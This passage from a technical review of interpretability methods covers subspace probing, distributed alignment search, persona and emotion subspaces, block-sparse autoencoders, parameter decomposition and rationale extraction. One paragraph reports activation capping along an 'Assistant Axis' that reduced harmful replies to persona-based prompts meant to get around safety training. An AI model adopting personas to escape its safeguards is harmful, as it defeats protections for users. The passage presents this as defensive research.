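where both accuracies come from the best probe available. Rank cannot be minimised by gradient descent, so they tried each d from 1 to 32 and then 64, 128 and so on. For each value they trained a projection to d dimensions together with a probe that read the projected vectors.

A powerful probe might succeed by memorising words, so the study added control tasks with arbitrary labels. In the control for part of speech, each word gets a random tag and keeps it wherever it occurs. If a small subspace were enough for these labels too, the result for real grammar would mean little. The table gives the number of dimensions needed, out of 1,024 for ELMo and 768 for BERT, with the probe's accuracy in brackets.

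| Layer | Part of speech | Control | Grammatical relation | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | 5 (93%) | 256 (88%) | 3 (93%) | 512 (40%) |
| BERT, layer 1 | 5 (84%) | 128 (80%) | 6 (88%) | 256 (43%) |
| BERT, layer 12 | 10 (85%) | 256 (68%) | 6 (88%) | 24 (20%) |

In every layer tested, part of speech needed only 4 to 10 dimensions to distinguish 45 tags. The 24 dimensions in the last cell are less impressive than they look, because the control probe did so badly on that layer that a small subspace could easily come within five points of its best score. A third task, finding which word another word depends on, needed 11 to 21 dimensions, but its control needed about as few, and Hernandez and Andreas suspect that this control was too easy.

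The probe was a small non-linear network, so these results show that the subspace contains the information, but not that each tag has its own direction there. Linear probes were generally somewhat less accurate.

They then tested whether a few neurons would do as well as a few directions. Starting from a trained 10-dimensional probe, they removed BERT's 768 neurons one by one, each time choosing the neuron whose removal hurt accuracy least. To stay within five points of the best accuracy, they had to keep more than half the neurons. A smaller set might exist, because the search removed one neuron at a time and never retrained the probe, but the gap between 10 directions and several hundred neurons is large.

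A property can be low-rank without being sparse in neurons. For example, a model could represent tense as the average of all 768 coordinates. That is a single direction, but someone who kept only ten neurons would see very little of it.

Hernandez and Andreas also tested whether BERT uses these subspaces. They found a 4-dimensional subspace that distinguishes kinds of noun and a 3-dimensional one for kinds of verb. They removed each from BERT's final layer by multiplying the activations by I − UUᵀ, where the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The test sentences included "The author that the senators hurt is okay", with either the subject or the main verb hidden. Removing the noun subspace made BERT worse at choosing between "author" and "authors" but not at choosing the verb, and removing the verb subspace did the reverse. BERT still predicted the right kind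 of word in each position. For example, the probability it gave to nouns in the subject position only fell from .85 to .82.

### Swapping the contents of a subspace

Distributed alignment search (DAS) tests what a subspace represents by replacing its contents and checking whether the output changes as a hypothesis predicts. Deleting the subspace would show only that the model needs something in it. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) start with a simple algorithm that the network might be following. They run the network on a base input and a source input, then replace the part of the base activation that lies in a chosen subspace with the corresponding part of the source activation. If that subspace holds one of the algorithm's variables, the output should match what the algorithm gives for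 the base input when that variable takes its value from the source.

If the rows of B are k perpendicular directions of length one, h is the base activation and s is the source activation, the new activation is

h′ = h + Bᵀ(Bs − Bh)

One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. It rotates the two inputs by 20 degrees to get two neurons, adds the neurons and subtracts 1.8, and a positive total means true. The base input (0, 1) gives neurons (−0.34, 0.94), and the source input (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Replacing the base's p with the source's should make the output true. The network stores p along the direction (0.94, 0.34), which involves both neurons, so copying only the first neuron transfers only part of the change. The total is then 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still false and could wrongly suggest that the network doesn't store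 p separately. Swapping the value along p's direction, which is 0 for the base and 1 for the source, adds (0.94, 0.34) to the base neurons. They become (0.60, 1.28), and the total is 0.08, which is true.

In a real network, nobody knows the right direction beforehand. DAS keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to find the rotation in which the network's outputs after swaps best match the algorithm's. The match is scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps that produce the output the algorithm predicts.

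Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on two pairs of objects, where the answer is true if both pairs match or neither does. They proposed that the network first checks whether each pair matches and then compares the results. In the first layer, DAS found subspaces for the two checks with an accuracy of 1.00. A search over groups of neurons reached only .60, and the neuron grouping closest to the DAS solution reached .73. The rival hypothesis that the layer stores the identity of the first object scored about .5, no better than chance.

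Their experiment with BERT was less clear-cut. The model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, as when "taxi" becomes "car". DAS found a subspace for whether one word entails the other, and another for whether the sentence contains a negation, again with an accuracy of 1.00. But each had 256 dimensions, so together they took up two-thirds of the activation. The entailment subspace also split almost perfectly into two smaller ones that held the identities of the two words. BERT had apparently stored the words rather than the relation between them, although the first result alone would have suggested that it stored the relation.

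Geiger and colleagues also ran DAS on untrained networks, where there should be nothing to find. DAS could not raise the score in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input. A successful swap can therefore be misleading when DAS searches a very large space.

DAS originally needed a manual search for the right number of dimensions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applies DAS to the language model Alpaca, introduced a version that learns this number during training. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) benchmarked several ways of finding such variables in language models. DAS did best, while SAE latents were no better than ordinary neurons. DAS had the advantage of training on the variable in question, but that is also the argument for using it when the variable is known. Non-linear methods may do better than linear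 subspaces, however. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which used the same benchmark, methods with non-linear components improved results substantially.

### Emotions, traits and personas

Since 2025, researchers have looked for low-dimensional subspaces behind the emotions and personalities that chatbots express. They typically collect text that shows a trait, average the model's activations on it, and subtract the average for other traits or for the opposite one. This gives one vector per trait, and they then use PCA to check whether the vectors share a lower-dimensional subspace.

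*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) did this with 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories the model had written. The first component correlated at .81 with human ratings of valence (how pleasant an emotion is), and the second at .66 with ratings of arousal (how intense it is). *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026) repeated the analysis on six versions of Google's Gemma 2. The valence correlation ranged from .71 to .78, while the arousal correlation ranged from .36 to .67.

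In *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-7B play characters at opposite ends of 385 personality scales, such as warm–cold. The two leading components correspond to intellectual competence and social warmth, which psychologists had already found in people's impressions of each other. The relations among the model's trait vectors correlated at .77 with those in millions of human ratings of fictional characters, and at .71 after the researchers excluded comparisons between near-synonyms. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports an even more compact space for the "Big Five" personality traits. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied roles instead of traits, asking three models to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost.

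As a baseline, the last column of the table shows what PCA would find if the vectors were equally long and all at right angles to each other.

| Study | Vectors | Result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | 171 | 2 components hold 41% of variance | 1% |
| Hollowell | 171 | 2 components hold 40–45% | 1% |
| Geng and colleagues | 385 | 2 components hold 59% | 0.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | 377–463 | 4–19 components hold 70% | about 260–320 components |
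| *Activation-Space Personality Steering* | 5 | 3 components hold over 90% | 75% |

The Big Five result is weak evidence because five vectors span at most four dimensions once their mean is subtracted. The other results are far from the baseline. But these percentages describe differences among the trait vectors, not among activations in general. When Lu and colleagues measured activations in ordinary chats, the persona components accounted for only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance.

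The individual axes are also less certain than the space they span. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports that in the base version of Gemma 2 27B, the second and third components explain 13.4% and 11.6% of the variance. Because these shares are so close, a small change in the data can rotate one component into the other, so "the arousal axis" may not be a single component. *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) instead fits a direction to human ratings using several components. This raised the correlation for valence from .89 to .97, and the correlation for arousal reached .87.

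Finding a familiar psychological structure does not show that a model does anything sophisticated with it. Sofroniew and colleagues call the geometry unsurprising and expect that a simple embedding model might have it too. In Hollowell's study, vectors built from Gemma's embedding table, before any layer had run, correlated at about .5 with human valence ratings. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) finds that averaged static word vectors reproduce much of the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded from activations, even for stories that never name the emotion.

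Lu and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the activations and observed what the models did. Their first principal component ran from fantastical characters to roles like those of a typical AI assistant, and roles' positions along it correlated above .92 between every pair of models. The later components matched less well. For their interventions, they used a direction they called the Assistant Axis, which is the average activation of the model acting as itself minus the average role vector. They did not use PCA for this because the first component is not guaranteed to have the same meaning in another model.

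Pushing activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human life or another name. To prevent such drift, Lu and colleagues set a minimum value τ along the axis v, taken here to have length one:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's coordinate along the axis. If τ is 2, the rule adds 1.5 times v to an activation whose coordinate is 0.5 and leaves one whose coordinate is 3 unchanged. The researchers applied the rule at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60% on prompts that use a persona to get around safety training, with no overall loss on four tests of ability. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same evaluations, so the benefit on new prompts could be smaller.

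## The case for combining the two: small subspaces that are rarely active

A sparse autoencoder finds thousands of features at once but gives each latent a single direction. A subspace can give a property several directions, but the methods that search for one usually handle one labelled property at a time. Some researchers combine the two ideas and describe an activation as a sum of contributions from a few small subspaces:

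x ≈ D₁z₁ + D₂z₂ + … + D_Gz_G, with most of the z's equal to zero

The columns of D₁ are the few directions that span the first subspace, and the short vector z₁ gives the activation's position in it. Together they form a block. An active block indicates that a feature is present, and the position within the block indicates the feature's value. For example, one block might be active when the text mentions any weekday, with its coordinates indicating which day.

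### Weekdays in a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found the best-known examples in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They grouped SAE latents with similar dictionary directions, rebuilt activations from one group at a time and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days of the week formed a circle in calendar order in one group's plot, as did the months and the years of the 20th century in the plots of other groups. Mistral 7B also had circles for days of the week and months.

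A pair of coordinates may describe two separate features rather than one two-dimensional feature. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation and shift can separate it into parts that are statistically independent or never occur together. Latitude and longitude might be reducible because they could vary independently, and a code with one direction per dog breed is reducible because only one breed is active at a time. On a circle of radius one, by contrast, the coordinates constrain each other, so if the first is 1, the second must be 0.

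Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B also seem to compute with these circles. Mistral correctly answered 31 of 49 weekday questions, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 125 of 144 similar questions about months. Llama answered 29 and 143 correctly. The researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle, but it answered only 8 of the weekday questions correctly.

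It is unclear how common such features are. The three circles in GPT-2 ranked 9th, 15th and 28th among 1,000 groups on a measure of irreducibility. Engels and colleagues could not say why they found so few other interpretable examples.

### How a sparse autoencoder breaks up a circle

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius one, and only one latent may be active at a time. A latent can only reconstruct points along its own direction, so its error for a point at an angle φ from that direction is sin φ. With N evenly spaced latents, the error is largest midway between two neighbors, 180/N degrees from each. Keeping every error below 0.1 takes 32 latents, and below 0.01 takes 315. Each latent then represents only a short arc of the circle.

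Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a general version. If a feature fills d dimensions and only k latents can be active for it, with k less than d, the number of latents needed grows at least as fast as

(1/ε)^((d − k)/k)

where ε is the largest error allowed, relative to the feature's size. For a circle with one active latent the exponent is 1, so ten times the precision takes ten times as many latents. For a sphere it is 2, and the same gain takes a hundred times as many.

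Allowing two active latents removes this geometric problem, but an L1 penalty still favors adding more latents. For the point (2, 2) and the earlier objective with λ = 1, the best code using a horizontal and a vertical latent is (1.5, 1.5), with a squared error of 0.5 and a penalty of 3, for a total loss of 3.5. Adding a diagonal latent and using it alone lowers the total to 2.58, even though the original two latents could already reconstruct the point exactly. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding any new direction within the subspace lowers the average loss, unless the penalty is too strong. Their proof covers L1 but not TopK.

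All this matters less if the model uses only a few points on the circle. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved activations around the weekday circle of Llama 3.1 8B at a steady pace, starting from an early layer. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had found that "very late" on a given day lies closer to the next day, which suggested that time of day might fill the gaps. In the new study, clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" shifted activations about as far as clock times did, and moving along the circle had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted.

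Gupta and colleagues conclude that the weekdays behave like seven separate states arranged in a circle. Seven ordinary latents could represent which day it is, so the main advantage of a weekday block would be keeping the days' arrangement in one unit. The case for blocks would be stronger for features with many values or a continuous range of them.

### A penalty on whole blocks

Group sparsity replaces the L1 penalty with the sum of the blocks' lengths:

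‖z₁‖ + ‖z₂‖ + … + ‖z_G‖

where ‖z₁‖ is the square root of the sum of squares in the first block. The table compares the two penalties for a code with two blocks of two coordinates, separated by a semicolon.

| Code | Active blocks | L1 | Sum of block lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4; 0, 0) | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| (3, 0; 4, 0) | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| (5, 0; 0, 0) | 1 | 5 | 5 |

The L1 penalty on the values 3 and 4 is the same whether they are in one block or two, while the group penalty is lower when they share a block. Rotating the axes inside that block can change (3, 4) into (5, 0), which reduces the L1 penalty from 7 to 5 but leaves the group penalty at 5. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that a penalty on a subspace should behave this way, since the same point can be written along any set of axes. The drawback is that group sparsity doesn't single out one set of axes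 within a block, so the coordinates there are as arbitrary as in any other subspace.

The block version of soft thresholding shortens a block without changing its direction. With a threshold of 1, the block (3, 4) shrinks from length 5 to 4 and becomes (2.4, 3.2), while a block shorter than 1 becomes zero. Subtracting 1 from each coordinate separately would give (2, 3), which points in a slightly different direction and could represent a different value of the feature.

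### Sparse autoencoders built from blocks

Dalili and Mahdavi's subspace-aware sparse autoencoder, SASA, applies the TopK rule to whole blocks, ranked by length, so it needs no penalty on the number of active blocks. It penalises the dimension of each block through the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the map from the activation to the block's reconstruction. The nuclear norm stands in for rank, the number of non-zero singular values, just as L1 stands in for L0. In a synthetic test, the penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, so it removed only some of the unneeded dimensions.

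The SASA model trained on GPT-2 Small had 4,096 blocks of six directions, with 20 blocks active per token. It was compared with three ordinary SAEs that had the same total number of directions and a similar number of active coordinates.

| Measure | SASA | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction kept (higher is better) | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Full absorption of first-letter features (lower is better) | 8.7% | 21.4% at best |
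| Accuracy at identifying members of a family (higher is better) | 86.2% | 68.9% at best |
| Automatic explanation score (higher is better) | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

Absorption occurs when a specialised latent takes over part of a broader feature. For example, a latent for words beginning with S might not activate on "snake" because the latent for snakes already encodes the first letter. This is one reason Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive latent as proof that a feature is absent.

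In the family test, a classifier had to identify, for example, which month a text mentions, using either one block or up to six latents chosen for detecting months in general. An SAE with a separate latent for each month would need about twice that many, so the test favors blocks. Dalili and Mahdavi plausibly suggest that the explanation score is lower for blocks because a single description may not fit a block that combines several related values.

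They also tested a months block in Mistral 7B, using prompts on which the model gave month names a total probability of 86.1%. Removing the part of the activation that lay in the block's subspace reduced that probability to 40.9%, while a random control had no effect.

The proof that SASA's objective recovers the right subspace assumes a single feature, spread evenly over a sphere. Real activations contain several features at once, and nobody has proved that the encoder selects the right blocks in that case. Dalili and Mahdavi often had to interpret the coordinates within a block by hand.

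Fel and colleagues tested similar autoencoders on vision models, where the recovered concepts typically had two to four dimensions. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) tested one of these designs on synthetic data with 128 known features, half straight lines and half curved shapes. Its blocks explained 77% of the variance in the features on average. An ordinary SAE's latents explained 36%, or up to 65% after the researchers grouped them.

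But some features still split across two blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. Other blocks, with three directions each, merged up to three one-dimensional features. Using blocks of one, two and three directions didn't help, because training failed to match features to blocks of the right size. A rule that makes overlapping blocks compete instead of being active together did help, raising the share of well-recovered shapes from 77% to 90%.

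### Dividing up the whole space

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) rotates the entire activation space and divides the new coordinates into orthogonal subspaces. Every subspace holds part of every activation, so the sparsity is within each subspace, where only one of many possible values is present at a time. Huang and Hahn argue that such mutually exclusive values are common in language. For example, if the previous token is "the", it cannot be any other word. A group of mutually exclusive values can therefore be stored in superposition within a few dimensions, orthogonal to the other groups.

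In the right subspace, then, activations should gather along a few lines, and most tokens should have a close neighbour. Neighbour distance minimisation (NDM) looks for the rotation that minimises each token's distance to its nearest neighbour, summed over the subspaces. Suppose four tokens have activations (0, 0), (0, 4), (4, 0) and (4, 4), with one two-valued variable on each axis. Along either axis, every token has the same position as another, so the total distance is zero. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees raises the average distance per token, summed over both axes, to 2.83. PCA could not distinguish these rotations, because the four points have the same variance in every direction.

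The sizes of the subspaces also have to come from the data. NDM starts with many small subspaces and merges any two whose mutual information, a measure of how much can be inferred about one from the other, exceeds a threshold.

In a toy network that stored two groups of 20 features in 12 dimensions, NDM separated the groups almost perfectly. Huang and Hahn also tested it on GPT-2 Small, using circuits that earlier researchers had mapped. They replaced the contents of one subspace at a time and measured how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces, with 0 meaning evenly spread. NDM averaged 0.71 over five tests, against 0.56 for the best of five baselines and 0.38 for the better PCA version. However, the best baseline beat NDM on two of the tests before the scores were adjusted for the subspaces' size or variance. Huang and Hahn also report that a 2-billion-parameter model has separate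 subspaces for knowledge from the prompt and knowledge from training.

The assumption that a model stores its variables in orthogonal subspaces remains unproven. If it stores more independent variables than it has dimensions, no partition into orthogonal subspaces can separate them all. Huang and Hahn reply that their objective still makes the subspaces as independent as possible.

### Taking the weights apart

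Parameter decomposition applies the same combination to the model's weights, writing each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Each part measures the activation along its v and writes the result along its u. The aim is for only a few parts to matter for any given token. A singular value decomposition (SVD) also gives rank-one parts, but never more of them than the rank of the matrix. *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, the 2025 paper that introduced the approach, notes that SVD therefore cannot identify mechanisms in superposition.

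*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) trains small networks to estimate each part's importance for a given input, a number g from 0 to 1. The method multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1 and requires the model's output to stay the same. A penalty on the importances pushes g towards zero unless the output needs the part. Random scaling catches cases that deleting all the unimportant parts together would miss. For example, if one part adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both must count as important.

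SPD recovered the known mechanisms in toy models. However, it splits a mechanism that spans several ranks or layers into several parts, which someone has to group afterwards. That was easy in the toy models because the right groups were known. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extends SPD to small transformers and notes that the random deletions make the training signal noisy.

VPD, a successor, searches for the most damaging combinations of deletions. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. VPD penalises importance, with an extra penalty for parts that matter on many tokens. It also penalises any difference between the sum of the parts and the original weights. VPD used about 10,000 parts, of which an average of 205 mattered for each token. Halving or quadrupling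 the number of available parts hardly changed how many it used, which suggests that it avoids feature splitting. Most parts in the attention layers spanned several heads. For example, one pair of parts made several heads attend to the preceding tokens.

Running the model with only the important parts raised its prediction loss from 2.71 to 2.94, about where the original was 12% of the way through training. The label "unimportant" was also not fully reliable. When the researchers searched for harmful deletions among the parts with that label, the KL divergence (a measure of the gap between two probability distributions) between the original output and the new one was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 25 after 160. The researchers had expected some failures under an unlimited search, and they do not know how much robustness to demand.

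Larger models have required a different training signal. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tie each part to a sparse feature of the activations and train the parts to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than that of the whole model. They decomposed one matrix in each of three models, the largest of them Qwen-3-8B, with 32 parts active on average. Their parts are easier to interpret than VPD's. On Gemma-2-2B, a language model judge tried to pick out an intruder from a set of texts that activate the same part. It succeeded 62% of the time with the new method's parts and 20% with VPD's, which is no better than guessing. But the new method drops VPD's requirement that unimportant parts be removable in any combination, because Cao and colleagues found that this requirement had mixed or negative effects. The new parts have therefore passed a weaker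 test of whether the model computes with them.

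## Explaining a decision by a few input words

Input words already mean something to a reader, unlike latents and blocks. If a model predicts that a reviewer gave a beer five stars for its appearance and marks "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color" as the basis for its prediction, a person can quickly check the decision. Researchers call such a selection a rationale. Supporters argue that the best explanation of a decision is a short list of the words that it was based on.

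In *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) required a rationale to be short and to produce, on its own, nearly the same prediction as the full text. They assumed that a short selection is interpretable, which later researchers tested with human readers.

### A selector and a classifier

A rationale model consists of two networks. The selector reads the whole text and gives each word a mask value z, which is 1 to keep the word and 0 to hide it. The classifier sees only the kept words and makes the prediction. Lei and colleagues trained both networks together to minimise

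‖ŷ − y‖² + λ₁ Σₜ zₜ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

Here ŷ is the prediction and y the correct answer. The second term counts the kept words, so it is an L0 penalty on the mask. The third counts the switches between kept and hidden words, which favours whole phrases. With λ₂ = 2λ₁, as in the beer-review experiments, keeping four consecutive words in the middle of a text adds 8λ₁ to the loss, while keeping four isolated words adds 20λ₁. Training uses no labels for which words the selector should keep.

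Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews with separate ratings for appearance, smell and palate. In about 1,000 of the reviews, annotators had labelled each sentence with the aspects it discusses. When the model kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96% of those words came from sentences about appearance. For the 13% of words with the highest weights in an ordinary attention model, the figure was 81%. These results depend on the choice of training data. A beer that scores well on one aspect tends to score well on the others, so Lei and colleagues trained the model on reviews in which this correlation was weaker. With ordinary reviews, the model might have selected words about smell to predict the appearance rating.

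Selecting words can also remove noise. In a search for similar questions on a technical forum, using about 12% of each question's words gave a mean average precision (a measure of ranking quality) of 54.6, compared with 53.0 for the full body of the question. However, the selector could also use the question's title, and the title alone gave 60.0.

Training is difficult because a mask of zeros and ones, like any L0 count, gives no gradient to follow, and a text of n words has 2ⁿ possible masks. Lei and colleagues sampled masks and made the ones with a low loss more likely, which gives a noisy training signal. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, drew each mask value from a distribution they call HardKuma. It takes a random number between 0 and 1, stretches the range slightly, for example to between −0.1 and 1.1, and moves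 anything outside 0 and 1 back to the nearer end. With one choice of shape, the result is exactly 0 about 16% of the time, exactly 1 about 21% of the time, and otherwise something in between. The selector sets the shape for each word. The probability of a zero has a simple formula, so the expected number of kept words does too:

expected L0 = Σᵢ (1 − P(zᵢ = 0))

This quantity changes smoothly, so training can follow its gradient. Bastings and colleagues also adjusted the penalty weight during training until the model kept a chosen share of the text. On film-review sentences with five sentiment classes, keeping about 40% of the text gave 45.8% accuracy, compared with 42.2% for sampled masks and 47.4% for the full text. Most of the words the model dropped were neutral in sentiment. However, a mask value between 0 and 1 gives the classifier a weakened version of a word, so a list of kept words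 omits how much each one was weakened.

### Setting a target length

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, replaced the length penalty with a target. The information bottleneck principle is to keep as little information as possible about the input while keeping as much as possible about the answer. Their selector masks whole sentences, and training minimises the average over sampled masks of

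−log q(y | kept sentences) + β Σⱼ KL(pⱼ ‖ π)

where q is the probability the classifier gives to the correct answer, pⱼ is the probability of keeping sentence j, and π is the target share. The KL divergence is zero when pⱼ equals π. If π is 0.2, a sentence with a 90% chance of being kept adds 1.15, and one that is certain to be hidden adds 0.22. Under an ordinary length penalty, by contrast, keeping nothing is always cheapest.

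With a target of keeping 20% of the sentences, this method kept 22% on a set of yes/no questions. A length penalty that switched off below the target kept only 4%. The next table gives the method's weighted F1, a score that combines precision and recall, on five tasks. The last column gives the scores of a model that Paranjape and colleagues trained and tested only on evidence marked by people.

| Task | Full text | Model's rationale | Human-marked evidence |
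|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 91.0 | 84.0 | 97.0 |
| Checking factual claims | 89.5 | 84.7 | 91.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 66.8 | 62.1 | 76.6 |
| Yes/no questions | 65.6 | 65.2 | 85.9 |
| Results of medical trials | 52.1 | 46.3 | 71.7 |

The rationale models scored between 0.4 and 7 points lower than models given the full text. The largest loss was on film reviews, even though the target there was to keep a generous 40% of the sentences. Sentences selected by people gave better results than the full text on every task, so a short text can be enough, and much of the difficulty seems to lie in finding the right sentences. (The people who marked the evidence may have known the answers, so their choices could reveal some of them.) When the selector learned from human-marked evidence for a quarter of the training examples, the score rose to 88.8 on factual claims and 66.4 on reading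 comprehension, close to the full-text results. On film reviews it reached only 85.4. A different network that masked words instead of sentences scored 93.5 on film reviews, so using a rationale does not have to lower the score by seven points.

Rationales can make a model's mistakes easier to understand. One reviewer disliked *Babe: Pig in the City* but began by praising the original *Babe* and mentioning other critics' enthusiasm for the sequel. The model selected such sentences as its rationale and wrongly predicted a positive review.

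### How the two networks can collude

The classifier can't use hidden words, but the selector reads the whole text, so the selector could make the decision itself and pass it on in code. For example, it could keep only the word "the" in every negative review and only "a" in every positive one. The classifier would soon learn the code and predict perfectly. With λ₂ = 2λ₁, one word in the middle of a text incurs a penalty of 5λ₁, while the informative phrase "pretty nasty towards the bottom" incurs 9λ₁, so the code gives a lower loss. Nothing in the training discourages this, because, as *Enhancing the Rationale-Input Alignment for Self-explaining Rationalization* (2023) explains, the two networks usually work together to minimise the same prediction error.

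In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019), researchers trained the model of Lei and colleagues on beer appearance and penalised rationales with more than 20% of the words or more than three separate pieces. The model tended to select colour words such as "dark-brown" and "yellow". These words are on topic, since most descriptions of a beer's appearance start with its colour, but they are weak evidence of whether the reviewer liked it. The paper treats their selection as a sign of collusion, although some colours may go with higher ratings.

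Collusion is harder to notice when the selected word looks sensible. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes a hypothetical film review that mentions Iran. The selector uses the word "Iran" to classify the review as negative, then outputs "disappointed" as the rationale. This rationale is short, sufficient and convincing, but it hides the real reason for the prediction. Checking whether the classifier can predict the answer from the rationale would not reveal the problem.

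One remedy is to train the two networks separately. FRESH, a method used in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings* (2022), scores how important each word is to a trained model, keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous span, and trains a separate classifier on them. Training then no longer rewards the selection step for inventing a code. But the scores still come from a model that has read the whole text, so they could favour "disappointed" even when the decision came from "Iran".

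*The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020) provides a more direct test by comparing human and machine readers. An explainer picks words from a text, and a reader who sees only those words guesses what a classifier decided. Treviso and Martins trained the explainer together with a simple machine reader. To keep the explainer from simply encoding the decision in its choice of words, they banned very common words and usually hid the decision from it. The explainer picked fewer than three words per text on average. For film reviews, the machine reader guessed the classifier's decision 98.5% of the time and people 96.8%. In the other task, the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The machine reader guessed correctly 93.5% of the time and people only 58.0%, so the machine reader evidently got information from the words that people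 could not.

### Attention weights that reach zero

Sparse attention is easier to train than a separate selector. An attention module gives each token's vector a weight and adds up the weighted vectors, and people often read these weights as the importance of the tokens. The usual function for turning scores s into weights is softmax:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so every token gets some attention. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed an alternative that picks the weights closest to the scores:

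minimise ‖p − s‖², with every pᵢ at zero or above and the weights adding up to 1

The solution subtracts a threshold τ from every score and sets negative results to zero. This is the soft thresholding from the first section, except that τ now depends on the scores, because the weights must add up to 1. For scores of (1.0, 0.6, 0.1), keeping the first two tokens requires τ = (1.0 + 0.6 − 1)/2 = 0.3. The third score is below τ, so the weights are (0.7, 0.3, 0).

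Two related functions allow other degrees of sparsity. The first, 1.5-entmax, lies between softmax and sparsemax. The second, sparsegen, has a setting λ below 1. In its simplest form, it divides the scores by 1 − λ before applying sparsemax, so a larger λ exaggerates the differences between scores and produces more zeros.

| Function | Weights for scores (1.0, 0.6, 0.1) |
|---|---|
| Softmax | (0.48, 0.32, 0.20) |
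| 1.5-entmax | (0.58, 0.32, 0.10) |
| Sparsegen, λ = −1 | (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) |
| Sparsemax (sparsegen with λ = 0) | (0.70, 0.30, 0) |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | (0.90, 0.10, 0) |

Sparse attention is about as accurate as softmax attention. On the sentence-pair task, Martins and Astudillo got 82.2% accuracy with sparsemax and 82.1% with softmax. On film reviews, Treviso and Martins got 91.8% with softmax, 91.5% with sparsemax and 91.1% with a HardKuma rationale model, but only 87.0% with a rationale model that used sampled masks.

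There was much less evidence that sparse attention is easier to interpret. Martins and Astudillo based this claim on four examples. In one, the model had to judge whether a sentence about a boy on a camel supports "A boy is riding an animal", and the only words with non-zero weights were "rides", "on" and "camel". *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks* (2022) adds indirect support. When a model made accurate predictions while attending to the wrong part of the input, its attention was usually not sparse. This makes sparsity reasonable to try, but does not show that sparse weights pick out the right words.

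### What the weights select

*Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (Meister, Lazov and colleagues, 2021) argues that the usual reading of attention weights confuses words with vectors. Earlier parts of the network have already mixed information from many words into each vector that attention weights. A weight of 1 on the vector at "camel" therefore doesn't mean that the decision depends on the word "camel" alone.

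They tested this on three two-class datasets: IMDb film reviews, film-review sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), and newsgroup posts (20News). They used an LSTM that reads the text in both directions and a small transformer. For each internal vector, they measured how much a small change to each input word would change the vector's length. They then computed the entropy of these influences, scaled so that 0 means a single word has all the influence and 1 means all words have equal influence.

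| Model | IMDb | 20News | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
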